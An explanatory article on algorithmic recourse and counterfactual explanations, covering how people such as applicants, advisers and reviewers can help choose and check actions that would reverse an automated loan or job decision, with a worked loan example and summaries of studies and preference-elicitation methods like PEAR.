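# Human-in-the-loop counterfactual interventions: involving people in choosing and checking recourse actions

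## What is a counterfactual intervention, and which people can be involved?

Banks, employers and public agencies use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a place on a programme. When a model rejects someone, software can compute what would have to be different about that person for the model to approve them. A counterfactual intervention is an action, or an ordered set of actions, that the person could carry out to make such a change before applying again. Human-in-the-loop methods involve people in choosing or checking these actions.

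A hypothetical lender uses a model with three features, or recorded facts about an applicant: yearly income, savings and debt, all in units of $10,000. The model doubles income, adds savings, subtracts three times the debt, and approves anyone who scores at least 6. An applicant with income 4, savings 1 and debt 2 scores 8 + 1 − 6 = 3, so the lender refuses the loan. A model that sorts people into groups is a classifier. In symbols, this one is a function h that takes an applicant's list of features x and returns 1 for approval or 0 for refusal.

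The applicant is three points short. The gap would close if income were higher by 1.5 ($15,000), savings were higher by 3 ($30,000), or debt were lower by 1 ($10,000). Each of these is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how a person's recorded features would have to differ for the model to decide otherwise. The applicant still needs to know where to find $30,000, or which of the three changes to attempt. Algorithmic recourse addresses this need by giving a person who received an unfavourable automated decision a way to obtain a favourable one by acting. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that alter the thing they predict, notes that specialists use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful here because much of the work for people lies in turning an explanation into an action.

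### From a different profile to an action

Data-mining researchers had already studied related ideas. Some worked on "inverse classification", which looks for the smallest change to a case that would move it into a preferred class, and others extracted "actionable knowledge" from classifiers. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) points out that the work on actionable knowledge mostly aimed to raise profits or meet another business goal. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) credits David Martens and Foster Provost with introducing counterfactual explanations in 2014, in work on classifying documents.

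Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) made the idea popular in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They examined the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and whether people could get a useful explanation of an automated decision when the model behind it has millions of internal variables. They proposed giving explanations that people can use without knowing how the model works. For example, a lender could tell a refused applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what could change to get a better result next time.

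To find such a statement, the software searches for a new list of features, x′, that produces the desired output and is as close as possible to the real list, x. Wachter and colleagues measure closeness by dividing the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. The choice of measure affects which features change. If the software simply adds up absolute changes for the invented loan, the closest approved profile has $10,000 less debt and nothing else altered. If it measures straight-line distance instead, the closest profile has about $4,300 more income, $2,100 more savings and $6,400 less debt. Wachter and colleagues favoured adding up absolute changes because this tends to alter few features, which makes the result easier to communicate.

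A statement that serves one of their three purposes may not serve another. One of their test cases was a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. For some Black students, the counterfactual included being white. A student could base a complaint on that, but it is useless as advice.

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) concentrated on advice. They defined recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model, and they changed the search in two ways. First, it considers only permitted actions: age can't fall, a doctorate can't be lost, and the number of credit cards stays a whole number. Second, it replaces plain distance with a cost function, a formula that estimates how hard a plan is to carry out. One of their cost functions uses percentiles,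 so that raising income from the 90th to the 95th percentile counts as harder than raising it from the 50th to the 55th. The output is a "flipset", a list of alternative changes, each enough to flip the decision. For linear models, which add up weighted features as the invented lender's does, their program can also prove that no permitted action would work.

A cost function is still a guess at how hard a change would be for a particular person. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives the example of two people who both need to earn $700 more a month, one of whom now earns $8,000 and the other $1,200. An ordinary distance measure treats the two raises as equal. Measuring changes in percentiles helps with this problem, but by default Ustun and colleagues assign the same cost to a one-percentile change in every feature. They suggest that a domain expert could set the relative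 difficulties instead.

The loan example shows how much depends on those costs. The table gives the cost of each plan under three sets of assumptions, and the last column includes a complication explained next.

| Plan | Cost if every unit costs 1 | Cost if a unit of debt costs 5 | Debt at 5, and each extra unit of income also adds 0.2 to savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income | 1.5 | 1.5 | about 1.36 |
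| Raise savings | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cut debt | 1 | 5 | 5 |

If the software treats a unit of each change as equally hard, it returns the debt cut. But suppose this applicant already spends everything left after rent on repayments, and paying off an extra unit of debt is five times as hard for them as earning or saving one. Then the income rise is by far the easiest plan. It becomes the easiest as soon as paying off a unit of debt is more than 1.5 times as hard as earning one. Nothing in the applicant's file shows whether paying off debt is that hard for them.

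### When one change brings another

So far we have treated the three features as independent. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argued in *Algorithmic Recourse* that real features rarely are. In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. According to a counterfactual explanation, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of only $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval. By the paper's cost measure, getting the raise is about half as hard as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

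To compute this, the software needs a structural causal model, which is a graph with equations that describe how changing one feature changes others. In the invented loan example, the graph has an arrow from income to savings, and the equation is savings = 0.2 × income + u, where u stands for everything else that affects this person's savings. The calculation then takes three steps.

1. Work out u from the record. The applicant has savings of 1 and an income of 4, so u = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
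2. Set income to its new value, and leave the savings equation as it stands.
3. Recompute whatever lies downstream. With an income of about 5.36, savings rise to about 1.27, and the score reaches 6.

Each extra unit of income now adds 2.2 points, so the applicant needs about 1.36 more units instead of 1.5. The arrow runs only from income to savings, so adding to savings does not raise income, and the savings plan still requires the full $30,000.

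In the technical literature, an "intervention" means setting one or more features in a causal model and letting the consequences follow. Beretta compares the older, non-causal approach to telling a mountaineer which refuge is nearest in a straight line, and the causal approach to reading the map and giving the quickest route, which may well lead to a different refuge.

Put together, the problem looks like this:

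minimise cost(A; x) over actions A

subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x), A ∈ F, x′ ∈ P

The goal is to find the lowest-cost action A for a person with features x that meets three conditions. The person's features after the action has taken effect, x′, must change the model's decision (validity). The action must belong to F, the set of actions the person can take (actionability). Finally, x′ must belong to P, the set of profiles that resemble those of real people in the data (plausibility).

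Actionability and plausibility are easy to confuse. The survey by Karimi and colleagues illustrates the difference with a doctoral student from the Middle East who can't get a US visa for a conference. Many similar students from other countries get one, so the profile "same student, different birthplace" is plausible, but the student can do nothing to reach it. Some features fall in between because people can change them only indirectly. A credit score, for example, changes when a person pays debts on time.

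Karimi and colleagues compared causal plans with plans taken directly from counterfactual explanations for 50 refused cases in a German credit dataset. The plans from counterfactual explanations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones under one type of model and 65% more under another. For one 32-year-old man, the counterfactual explanation amounted to waiting six years, while the causal plan had him wait one year and borrow $800 less. However, the researchers calculated effort using causal equations they estimated from the data and a formula they chose themselves. No applicant said which plan was easier or tried to carry one out.

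People rarely know the true causal model. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that without the true equations no method can guarantee that a plan will work, and offered methods that aim for a high probability instead. Wachter and colleagues had chosen to avoid causal models, partly because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to a lay audience. They thought a simpler assumption was sensible for checking a file for errors, but allowed that causal versions might help experts, such as doctors deciding which treatment would move a patient out of a risk group. That division seems fair, because a person who only wants to contest a refusal can do without a causal model, while a person about to spend two years on a plan needs somebody to have considered the causes involved.

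### Who can take part, and when

The institution already has h and can estimate P from its data, but it can't obtain the cost, the feasible set F or the causal links as easily. Karimi and colleagues, in the interventions paper, note that a structural causal model does not determine which actions are feasible or what form they take, so someone who understands what the features mean has to decide. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the notation by giving the cost and the feasible set a subscript u, for the individual user, so that two applicants with identical files can have different optimisation problems.

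Three kinds of people can be involved in choosing and checking a plan. The affected person is the subject of the model's decision and would carry out the plan. An adviser serves that person by helping them choose, and may know things about debt, careers or illness that they don't. A reviewer checks decisions or plans for the institution that uses the model, and answers to that institution even if they work in the same office as the adviser.

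All three can take part before the software computes any plan. The affected person can rule things out ("I can't take on more hours") or say which changes would be hardest. Budde and colleagues collect both kinds of statement so that the software never proposes impossible changes, though in their experiments they generated the preferences artificially because they lacked representative data from real people. An expert can specify the causal link between income and savings, or say how hard debt is to pay down. A reviewer can examine the model itself. Ustun and colleagues demonstrated such an audit on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. As they tuned a model to rely on fewer features, its accuracy hardly changed, but some people lost every route to approval. Those who still had a route typically had to change some feature by at least 39 percentiles, up from 20. They traced the lost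 routes to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, a problem no individual applicant could have found or fixed, and suggested replacing it with one that recorded only recent defaults.

People can also be involved in choosing between plans. A flipset lists several, and the affected person can pick one. How well they choose depends on what they know. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) notes that there may be too many features for a principled choice, and that users may not understand the prediction task. An adviser can help. *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability* (2023) describes career advice that lists the skills a job seeker would need for a given profession. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) describes a hypothetical clinician working out which features to change, by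 how much and in what order, and notes that some tools require the clinician to extract this information without the necessary technical training.

A reviewer can stop a plan before the institution releases it. Ustun and colleagues describe a case where that might be right, in which an applicant is likely to default and the plan would get them approved without making them any better able to repay. Following it would leave them with a loan they can't afford. If the lender computes a flipset for every refusal, the reviewer can also identify, without extra work, any applicant who has no way to get the model's approval, because that applicant's flipset will be empty. A reviewer can also consider applicants together, which matters when many people seek recourse from one provider and approvals are limited. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) contrasts this setting with the usual one of a single person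 and a single provider.

The last point at which people can be involved is after the applicant has acted on the recommendation. Ustun and colleagues warn that a person may make every change on a short list and still fail because a feature not on the list also changed. Suppose the software recommends that the invented applicant reduce their debt by $10,000, and they use their $10,000 in savings to pay it off. Debt falls to 1, savings fall to 0, and the new score is 8 + 0 − 3 = 5, which is one point short. The applicant finds out when the second refusal arrives. A reviewer who compared the two applications could see what had happened, and an adviser could have prevented it by asking where the $10,000 would come from.

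## What can a computed intervention get wrong, and who could notice?

By questioning the invented applicant, an adviser could have kept them from emptying their savings to pay off debt. But suppose the applicant had found the $10,000 elsewhere, and the lender had meanwhile raised its pass mark from 6 to 7. The applicant's new score of 6 would be too low, and an adviser could not have discovered this by questioning them.

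Every model has a decision boundary, which divides the profiles it approves from those it refuses. For the invented lender, the boundary is the set of profiles that score exactly 6. Applicants know their own circumstances, including many that no application form asks about, but they don't know where the boundary is. Lenders usually want to hide it, to protect trade secrets and to stop people from gaming the model. The lender's software uses only the boundary and the recorded features. People can therefore repair some faulty plans but can't spot others.

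The table lists six ways a plan can fail and who could notice each one before the applicant applies again. The entries follow from what each party can normally see, not from experiments. Someone who could notice a failure may still miss it.

| Failure | Example | Affected person | Adviser | Reviewer | Computer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances missing from the data | The plan requires longer hours, but the applicant looks after a parent | Yes | If they ask | Only if someone tells them | No |
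| Effort misjudged | The software ranks paying off debt as easiest, but repayments already take everything left after rent | Yes | If they ask | Only if someone tells them | Not until someone supplies the real costs |
| Model change or delay | The pass mark rises from 6 to 7 while the applicant pays off debt | No | No | Yes, if they know what changes the lender plans | Yes, once the new model exists |
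| Imperfect execution | The applicant pays off $8,000 instead of $10,000 and scores 5.4 | Knows how likely a shortfall is, but not whether it matters | Can help estimate how likely it is | Only with a computer test | Can show whether a given shortfall matters |
| Instability | A model favours two to four years in the same job, but not five | No | No | Only with a computer test | Yes |
| Competition | Two applicants reach the pass mark, and the lender has money for one loan | No | Rarely | Yes | Partly, by simulation |

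### Circumstances missing from the data

A lender rejects a credit application from a man who is thinking of moving to a job with better health insurance. According to the explanation he receives, he should increase his length of employment, which means staying in his current job. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses this case to show that sensible advice for getting a loan can be bad for other parts of a person's life. Health insurance isn't a feature in the credit model, so the software can't weigh it against the loan. The man would see the problem at once, and an adviser would find it by asking about his plans, but a reviewer at the lender would see only a valid recommendation.

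Timing matters too. Barocas and colleagues imagine a borrower who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, there is no point in pursuing it, because the borrower would qualify by then anyway. But another borrower with an identical file might need the money now, be able to move to a better-paid job right away, and prefer to change their income.

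Sometimes the missing circumstances make a plan impossible. Ustun and colleagues treated debt and savings accounts as features that people can change. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, object that whether someone can change them depends on the person. An American with a very large student loan at a high interest rate may never be able to pay it down, and US bankruptcy law rarely cancels student debt. An undocumented immigrant may be unable to open a savings account.

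Other changes are possible one at a time but not together. A person could take a master's degree, or work overtime to clear their debts, but probably couldn't do both at once. Plans from different institutions can also conflict. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an academic who fails to get any of the jobs they applied for. The research universities advise them to publish more, while the small liberal arts colleges advise them to stop publishing and build a teaching record. Each plan may be valid for the institution that issued it, so no institution would find a fault by testing only its own plan.

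The affected person may also know that the record is wrong. If a file shows a default on a loan that the applicant repaid, the applicant needs a correction, not a plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call seeking such a correction an appeal. They want every refusal to let applicants either contact a named authority, if they already fit the profile in the plan, or make the changes by a stated date.

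Barocas and colleagues consider a lender that tries to solve the problem by collecting more data. It learns about applicants' health, families and study plans, partly from social media, and adjusts its advice accordingly. They call the result an autonomy paradox because the explanation is supposed to give people more control over their lives, but to tailor it the lender has to intrude on the privacy that such control depends on. People tell their lawyers private things, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in their clients' interest. This is a good reason to let the affected person, or an adviser who works for them, fit the plan to their life. This solution is incomplete because, as Barocas and colleagues also point out, people may be unable to name every constraint that matters.

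### Effort, and what people want from a plan

Most methods look for the smallest change, on the assumption that people will find it the easiest. But which change is smallest depends on the measure, as the invented loan showed, and lenders' measures can differ. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income based on one lender's data and $10,000 based on a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice for reasons unrelated to the applicant.

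Researchers can ask people whether they prefer the smallest change. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) recruited 362 working people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. The participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income and submitted 16 facts about themselves, such as their education, job rank and working hours. Two weeks later, they received a refusal with five plans. The researchers drew each participant's plans from 4,057 other people's profiles, choosing one with the fewest changes, one with the smallest total change, and three at random.

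Participants rated every plan on two seven-point scales, one for whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal, which the researchers called acceptance, and one for whether they would carry it out. The researchers dropped 72 of the 1,810 evaluations because the plan contained a change that was impossible for that participant, leaving 1,738. They had already excluded changes that nobody can make, such as losing a degree, so those 72 give a rough idea of what general rules miss.

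Acceptance was unrelated to distance, whether the researchers counted the changes or added up their sizes. Some participants didn't believe that a small difference could explain a refusal. One person, given a plan to go from junior college to a university degree, wrote "That's it?" and gave it a 2. Another got a plan with ten changes, including a rise from ordinary employee to company president, and gave it a 7 because their career was so different from the one described.

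The doubters had a point, because a university degree would not have changed the decision by itself. Tominaga and colleagues refused everyone under a hidden rule that a loan could not exceed a quarter of the applicant's income, and they left income out of the plans so that it wouldn't dominate the answers. The acceptance ratings are therefore evidence of which explanations people find believable, and only indirectly of which plans they like. *From Explanation to Recommendation* argues that recourse is a problem of recommendation, not explanation, and the results for the other scale fit that view.

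Participants were most willing to act on plans that required the smallest changes. Their willingness fell as plans grew, then stayed roughly flat. One participant would have changed their working hours "in a heartbeat", while another, faced with eleven changes, objected to the time and money involved. So a distance measure can identify the very small plans that people are most willing to try, but it helps little in choosing between two larger ones. The loan was also imaginary, and nobody had to carry out a plan.

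Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, had people choose between plans instead of rating them. In their pilot, 20 crowd-workers looked at 20 refused loan applications, each with two possible plans. They preferred the plan with the smaller total change in 63.81% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers only used pairs in which total change disagreed with a second measure, which weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change, so the figure doesn't apply to plans in general. Total change predicted people's choices poorly, but the researchers' own guesses about effort did worse. One participant, for example, would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than asked for a smaller loan.

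The later study replaced those guesses with each person's own weights. Forty-one people completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first interview they made 25 choices between plans, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning a series of either-or choices into scores. This gave a personal version of the distance measure:

weighted distance = sum over features of wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

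Here wᵢ is how hard this person finds it to change feature i, and dividing by the feature's range puts dollars and credit scores on a common scale. In the second interview, participants made 15 new choices between a plan that was best by plain distance and one that was better by their own weights. On average, they chose the personally weighted plan 80.2% of the time. Earlier, when the researchers used one set of weights for everybody, most participants chose the weighted plan only 40 to 60% of the time.

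Choudhury and colleagues also looked for the limits of how much change participants would accept. The interviewer took a plan the participant liked and kept increasing the change it required, from $5,500 a month in income to $6,000, then $6,500, until the participant switched to the other plan or refused both. One participant wouldn't accept any plan that needed a credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments. Another didn't think their income could rise by more than 20% unless they changed jobs. Rounding the figures made almost no difference to what people chose.

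The researchers then combined the two findings into a rule that discards any plan that breaks one of the person's limits and predicts that they will choose the remaining plan with the lowest weighted distance. Where both plans were within the limits, the rule correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, or 84.4%. But the researchers warn that this figure may be too high because they built the rule from the same study's data. The 80.2% is better evidence, because the weights came from one interview and the choices from another. The participants came from student mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and they were imagining themselves as applicants, so the exact percentages may not carry over to people who have just been refused a real loan. The variation between people is harder to dismiss, and it means a lender can't fix misjudged effort by finding a better formula for everyone, because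 the formula needs information from each person.

### When the model changes before the person is ready

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a student who learns the minimum grade average for a computer science degree and spends a year retaking classes to reach it. Meanwhile, demand for the degree grows and the university raises the minimum, so the student's new average is still too low. The same thing can happen with credit, because lenders routinely retrain their scoring models, perhaps in response to a recession. Barocas and colleagues add that the lender's own advice could make retraining necessary if enough borrowers follow it to change the patterns in the data.

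Neither the student nor an adviser could have foreseen the new minimum by studying the plan more closely. A reviewer inside the institution might know that a change was coming and hold the plan back or shorten the time allowed. Once the new model exists, a computer can check every outstanding plan against it in one run. This protects people who are still deciding, but not someone who has already worked toward the old target for a year.

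A commitment from the institution would protect applicants if the model changes. Wachter and colleagues proposed treating a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that plans should either stay valid indefinitely or carry an expiry date. They also borrow a principle from European criminal law, under which the milder of two rules applies. An applicant could use the old standard if the new one is stricter, and everyone would get the new standard if it is more lenient. Such a promise moves the risk from the applicant to the lender, which may have to lend on terms it no longer considers safe. Only the institution can make this promise. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano say that a plan from an independent coach or consulting firm should at least come with a very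 clear warning that the rules may change.

### Falling short and going too far

People rarely hit a target exactly. If the invented applicant sets out to pay off $10,000 and manages only $8,000, the score is 5.4 and the lender refuses again. Aiming to pay off $12,000 would leave room for a $2,000 shortfall. The applicant, perhaps with an adviser, can help set this margin by judging how likely a bad month is, and the software can help by calculating how large a shortfall would still end in approval.

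In the invented lender's model, partial progress raises an applicant's score. The scores are monotonic, meaning a change in the recommended direction always helps, so paying off extra debt can never hurt. Barocas and colleagues point out that many models lack this property. A model might classify people with two to four years in their current job as good borrowers, but not people with five or more. An applicant who takes too long to reach the other targets could then overshoot the one for time in their current job.

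*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes what applicants tend to take for granted. A 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account learns that she needs $14,000. She plans to raise her income and save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that saving more than $14,000 would do no harm, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earning more. Whether she is right depends on the shape of the decision boundary, which she can't see. In one model the researchers plot, a person who works more hours than recommended ends up back on the unfavourable side of the boundary.

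One proposed remedy is an explanation card, on which the institution briefly states the conditions under which a plan holds. One card recommends that a person whom a model has classed as having a low income get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The plan still holds if the person works more than 32 hours, but not if they continue their education beyond a master's, for example with a doctorate, even though that exceeds the recommendation. A second card, based on German credit data, tells a loan applicant to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. That plan holds only as long as the applicant doesn't also open a checking account. An adviser could easily recommend one as a sensible step, and knowing about the applicant's life wouldn't reveal the mistake.

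A computer can find these conditions because it can query the model as often as necessary. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if it lies inside a region where the model approves everyone. Formally, the recommended profile must lie between a list of lower limits l and a list of upper limits u such that f(x) ≥ t for every profile x between them, where f is the model's score and t is the pass mark. Their cards use decision trees, which sort people through a chain of threshold questions, so the limits come directly from the thresholds along the chain.

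They also prove that a counterfactual without such a region is nearly useless as a guide to anything else. Take any continuous scoring function, and any finite set of other profiles. There is always another continuous function that gives those profiles exactly the same scores and also approves the recommended profile. Learning that one exact profile would succeed therefore tells the applicant nothing reliable about the profiles nearby, which is where a real person is likely to end up. (The cards also describe which similar applicants could succeed with the same change. A guarantee of that kind implies a region of approved profiles around the recommended one, so it too makes the explanation informative.)

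The cards are worked illustrations, and the researchers leave it to future studies to test whether applicants understand them. A card can also show that the region is too small to be useful. Then the applicant at least knows not to rely on the plan, and a reviewer has a reason not to issue it.

### When there are too few places

When applicants compete for limited places, other people's success can invalidate a plan even if the model stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four candidates and two places. The lower of the two successful candidates scores 0.51, so the software advises both rejected candidates to reach 0.51. They do, and they apply again alongside two newcomers, one of whom scores higher. That leaves one place for two people who both did what the software recommended.

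Ceccon and colleagues simulated this over many rounds. When the software used the last cut-off as everyone's target, only about 40% of the simulated applicants who completed their plans and reapplied got a place. The researchers then trained a program by trial and error to choose higher targets. It could raise that share to about 95%, but the plans became harder and fewer applicants completed them. Keeping a plan valid for five rounds instead of one made it harder still. The researchers also chose the formulas that determined when applicants failed at a change, put off reapplying or gave up when discouraged, so the 40% illustrates the problem and isn't an estimate for any real lender or university.

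*Your Recourse, My Loss?* treats recourse as matching applicants to lenders that each have a fixed number of loans to give. It assumes a central planner who coordinates the matching and knows how much effort every applicant would need to satisfy every lender. If there are enough loans for everyone, the planner can reduce the total effort by moving capacity to the lenders whose requirements suit the most people. Otherwise, some applicants go without a loan whatever the planner does.

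An applicant who sees only their own plan can't tell whether too many people have been advised to seek the same places. An adviser might suspect it if several clients are seeking them. A reviewer can check by counting the people with similar plans and comparing that number with the number of places. The reviewer could then insist that the institution tell applicants their chances, but the reviewer acts on behalf of the institution, which may prefer to have more applicants.

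### Why recourse matters, and who can afford to pursue it

Given all these ways to fail, an institution might decide to offer no recourse plans at all. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that this would undermine people's ability to make long-term plans. Much of adult life consists of long chains of plans. For example, someone needs a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. If the lender refuses the loan, everything after it is at risk. People can only plan this way if they trust that they will have some way to recover when an institution turns them down.

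Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls some goods "robust" because they provide a benefit across many possible situations, not only the actual one. A friend, for instance, is someone who would still be on your side if things went badly. Recourse is robust in the same sense because people benefit from being able to count on reversing a bad decision, even if that decision never happens. For readers who put dignity before consequences, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also argue that respecting people means respecting their capacity to set goals and direct their own lives. On either argument, a plan that expires without notice is a serious failure, because the person was relying on it.

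The same reasoning is an argument against recommending some plans that would work. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano discuss a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who could qualify only by having risky eye surgery. Recommending the surgery could imply that anyone who declines it has only themselves to blame. They would set a limit on how burdensome a route can be, above which the institution still shows the route but says plainly that it is probably too burdensome. A reviewer could also count how often applicants' routes exceed that limit, since a high number would point to a problem with the system rather than the applicants.

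Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also take seriously the objection that disadvantaged people are likely to need recourse most often but have the least time, energy, money and social connections to pursue it. They cite a Federal Reserve survey in which 46% of American adults said they couldn't meet an emergency expense of $400 without borrowing or selling something. Someone in that position may be unable to afford even a cheap plan. They reply that recourse already exists for the well-off, who can, for example, pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket. Making it available to everyone else would spread it more fairly, and societies can do that while also tackling poverty.

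Recourse takes work, and involving people in choosing their plans can add to it. Participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues spent about two hours explaining their preferences to an interviewer, and each received a $30 gift card. A refused applicant would probably have to find that time unpaid. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would let a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in the person's interest, take on part of the work. This could be a relative, a person with power of attorney or a court-appointed representative. Their example is a hospital patient on a morphine drip who can concentrate for only a few hours a day while an insurer refuses to pay for treatment. The patient's family could challenge the refusal, but they would still have to learn from the patient, or work out for themselves, which outcomes the patient would accept.

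## How can a system learn which actions a person can take?

An interviewer can find out what a refused applicant finds hard, but a lender that turns down thousands of people a month won't pay to interview them all. Applicants can't easily put numbers on the difficulty themselves, either. Many could say whether they would rather pay off $10,000 of debt or earn that amount, but few could say that one is 3.2 times as hard as the other. Preference elicitation software therefore asks each applicant a small number of well-chosen questions about which actions they would prefer, then works out the difficulty scores that best explain the answers.

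*Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2024) infers a cost for each feature from a limited number of comparisons between whole plans, so people don't have to compare every pair of features. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Choudhury and colleagues also used in their interviews.

This section covers three systems that fit plans to one person at a time. PEAR and HARE show people plans or outcomes and learn from their choices, while iCARMA asks questions before it computes any plan. Their designers tested all three on simulated people, using a program to generate each person's preferences and answers. The results below come from these simulations unless the text mentions real participants.

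### PEAR: learning from a few choices

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank customer who is advised to cut their monthly expenses. The customer has recently fallen seriously ill and has high medical bills, which don't appear in the file. PEAR (Preference Elicitation for Algorithmic Recourse) would show the customer a few complete plans, record which one they prefer, and repeat this several times before recommending anything.

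PEAR needs a cost function with gaps that the answers can fill. It uses this one:

cost of changing feature k = wₖ × |s′ₖ − sₖ| + sum over related features j of wⱼₖ × sⱼ

sₖ is the feature's present value and s′ₖ is the new one. The weight wₖ is how hard this person finds it to change the feature by one unit. The sum covers other features that make the change easier or harder. For example, a manager may find it easier to get a raise than an ordinary employee, so how hard it is to raise income depends on the person's job as well as the size of the raise.

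One action can change the cost of the next. De Toni and colleagues give an example with two features that both start at 1 and need to reach 2. The weights are 1 for the first feature, 0.5 for the second, and 1 for the first feature's effect on the cost of changing the second. Changing only the first feature costs 1, and changing only the second costs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Changing the first and then the second costs 1 + (0.5 + 2) = 3.5, because the first feature is already at 2 when the second is changed. In the opposite order, the same changes cost 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. PEAR therefore recommends actions in a particular order.

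The links between costs form a graph, but it isn't a structural causal model. With a causal model, software can estimate whether a degree would raise someone's salary. PEAR's graph records whether a degree would make a higher salary easier to get, which De Toni and colleagues think people can judge for themselves. The drawback is that PEAR treats each action as changing only one feature. If the invented applicant's savings grow with their income, PEAR would still ask for a raise of $15,000, when about $13,600 would be enough. (Tampieri, De Toni and Giudici (2026), in *Personalized Causal Recourse*, propose a human-in-the-loop method for causal recourse.)

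PEAR starts with a probability distribution over the weights, which could come from survey data or an expert's judgement. Suppose that for the invented applicant only the cost of paying off debt is uncertain. It has a 90% chance of being 1 per unit, the same as for income and savings, and a 10% chance of being 5. The expected cost of the debt cut is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. This is lower than the cost of the income rise (1.5) or the savings plan (3), so the software would recommend the debt cut if it didn't ask the applicant any questions.

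To decide which plans to show, PEAR uses a measure called the expected utility of selection. For each possible set of plans, it calculates how much the person could expect their favourite to cost them. The applicant's three plans make three possible pairs:

| Pair shown | Favourite's cost if debt costs 1 (90%) | Favourite's cost if debt costs 5 (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt cut or income rise | 1 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
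| Debt cut or savings | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Income rise or savings | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

PEAR would show the applicant the debt cut and the income rise, the pair with the lowest expected cost. This pair is also informative because the applicant's choice depends on how hard they find it to pay off debt, whereas a choice between the income rise and the savings plan would not. With more plans and larger sets, checking every combination would take too long, so PEAR builds each set one plan at a time, adding whichever plan improves the score most.

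People sometimes misjudge which plan would be easier for them. PEAR can allow for this with a logistic response model:

probability of choosing plan A = exp(−λ × cost of A) ÷ sum of exp(−λ × cost) over all the plans shown

The temperature parameter, λ, sets how reliably people choose the lower-cost plan. At zero they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the lower-cost plan. With λ = 1, an applicant for whom changing debt has a cost of 1 per unit would still choose the income rise about 38% of the time. If that cost were 5 per unit, the applicant would choose the income rise about 97% of the time.

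Suppose the applicant chooses the income rise. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that debt costs 5:

(0.10 × 0.97) ÷ (0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 0.22

The probability that the debt cut has a cost of 5 rather than 1 has risen from 10% to about 22%, which raises its expected cost from 1.4 to about 1.89. The software now recommends the income rise, which has a cost of 1.5. The debt cut's cost is still probably 1, but wrongly recommending it would add 3.5 to the applicant's cost, while wrongly recommending the income rise would add only 0.5. If the applicant had chosen the debt cut, the probability of the higher cost would have fallen to about 0.5%.

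The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the software had started with a 1% chance that debt costs 5, it would have needed three such answers to change its recommendation, assuming errors in the answers are independent. De Toni and colleagues warn that the starting distribution may describe some groups poorly, which makes their costs harder to learn. People in those groups would have to answer more questions to get equally good plans.

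After each choice, PEAR updates the profile as if the person had carried out the first action in their chosen plan, and asks the next question from there. This lets it learn how hard the later steps would be once the earlier ones were complete. After the last question, PEAR averages over the remaining uncertainty about the weights and searches for a plan that would win approval with little effort. A program that has learned by trial and error suggests promising actions, and a tree search explores sequences of them, much as a chess program explores sequences of moves.

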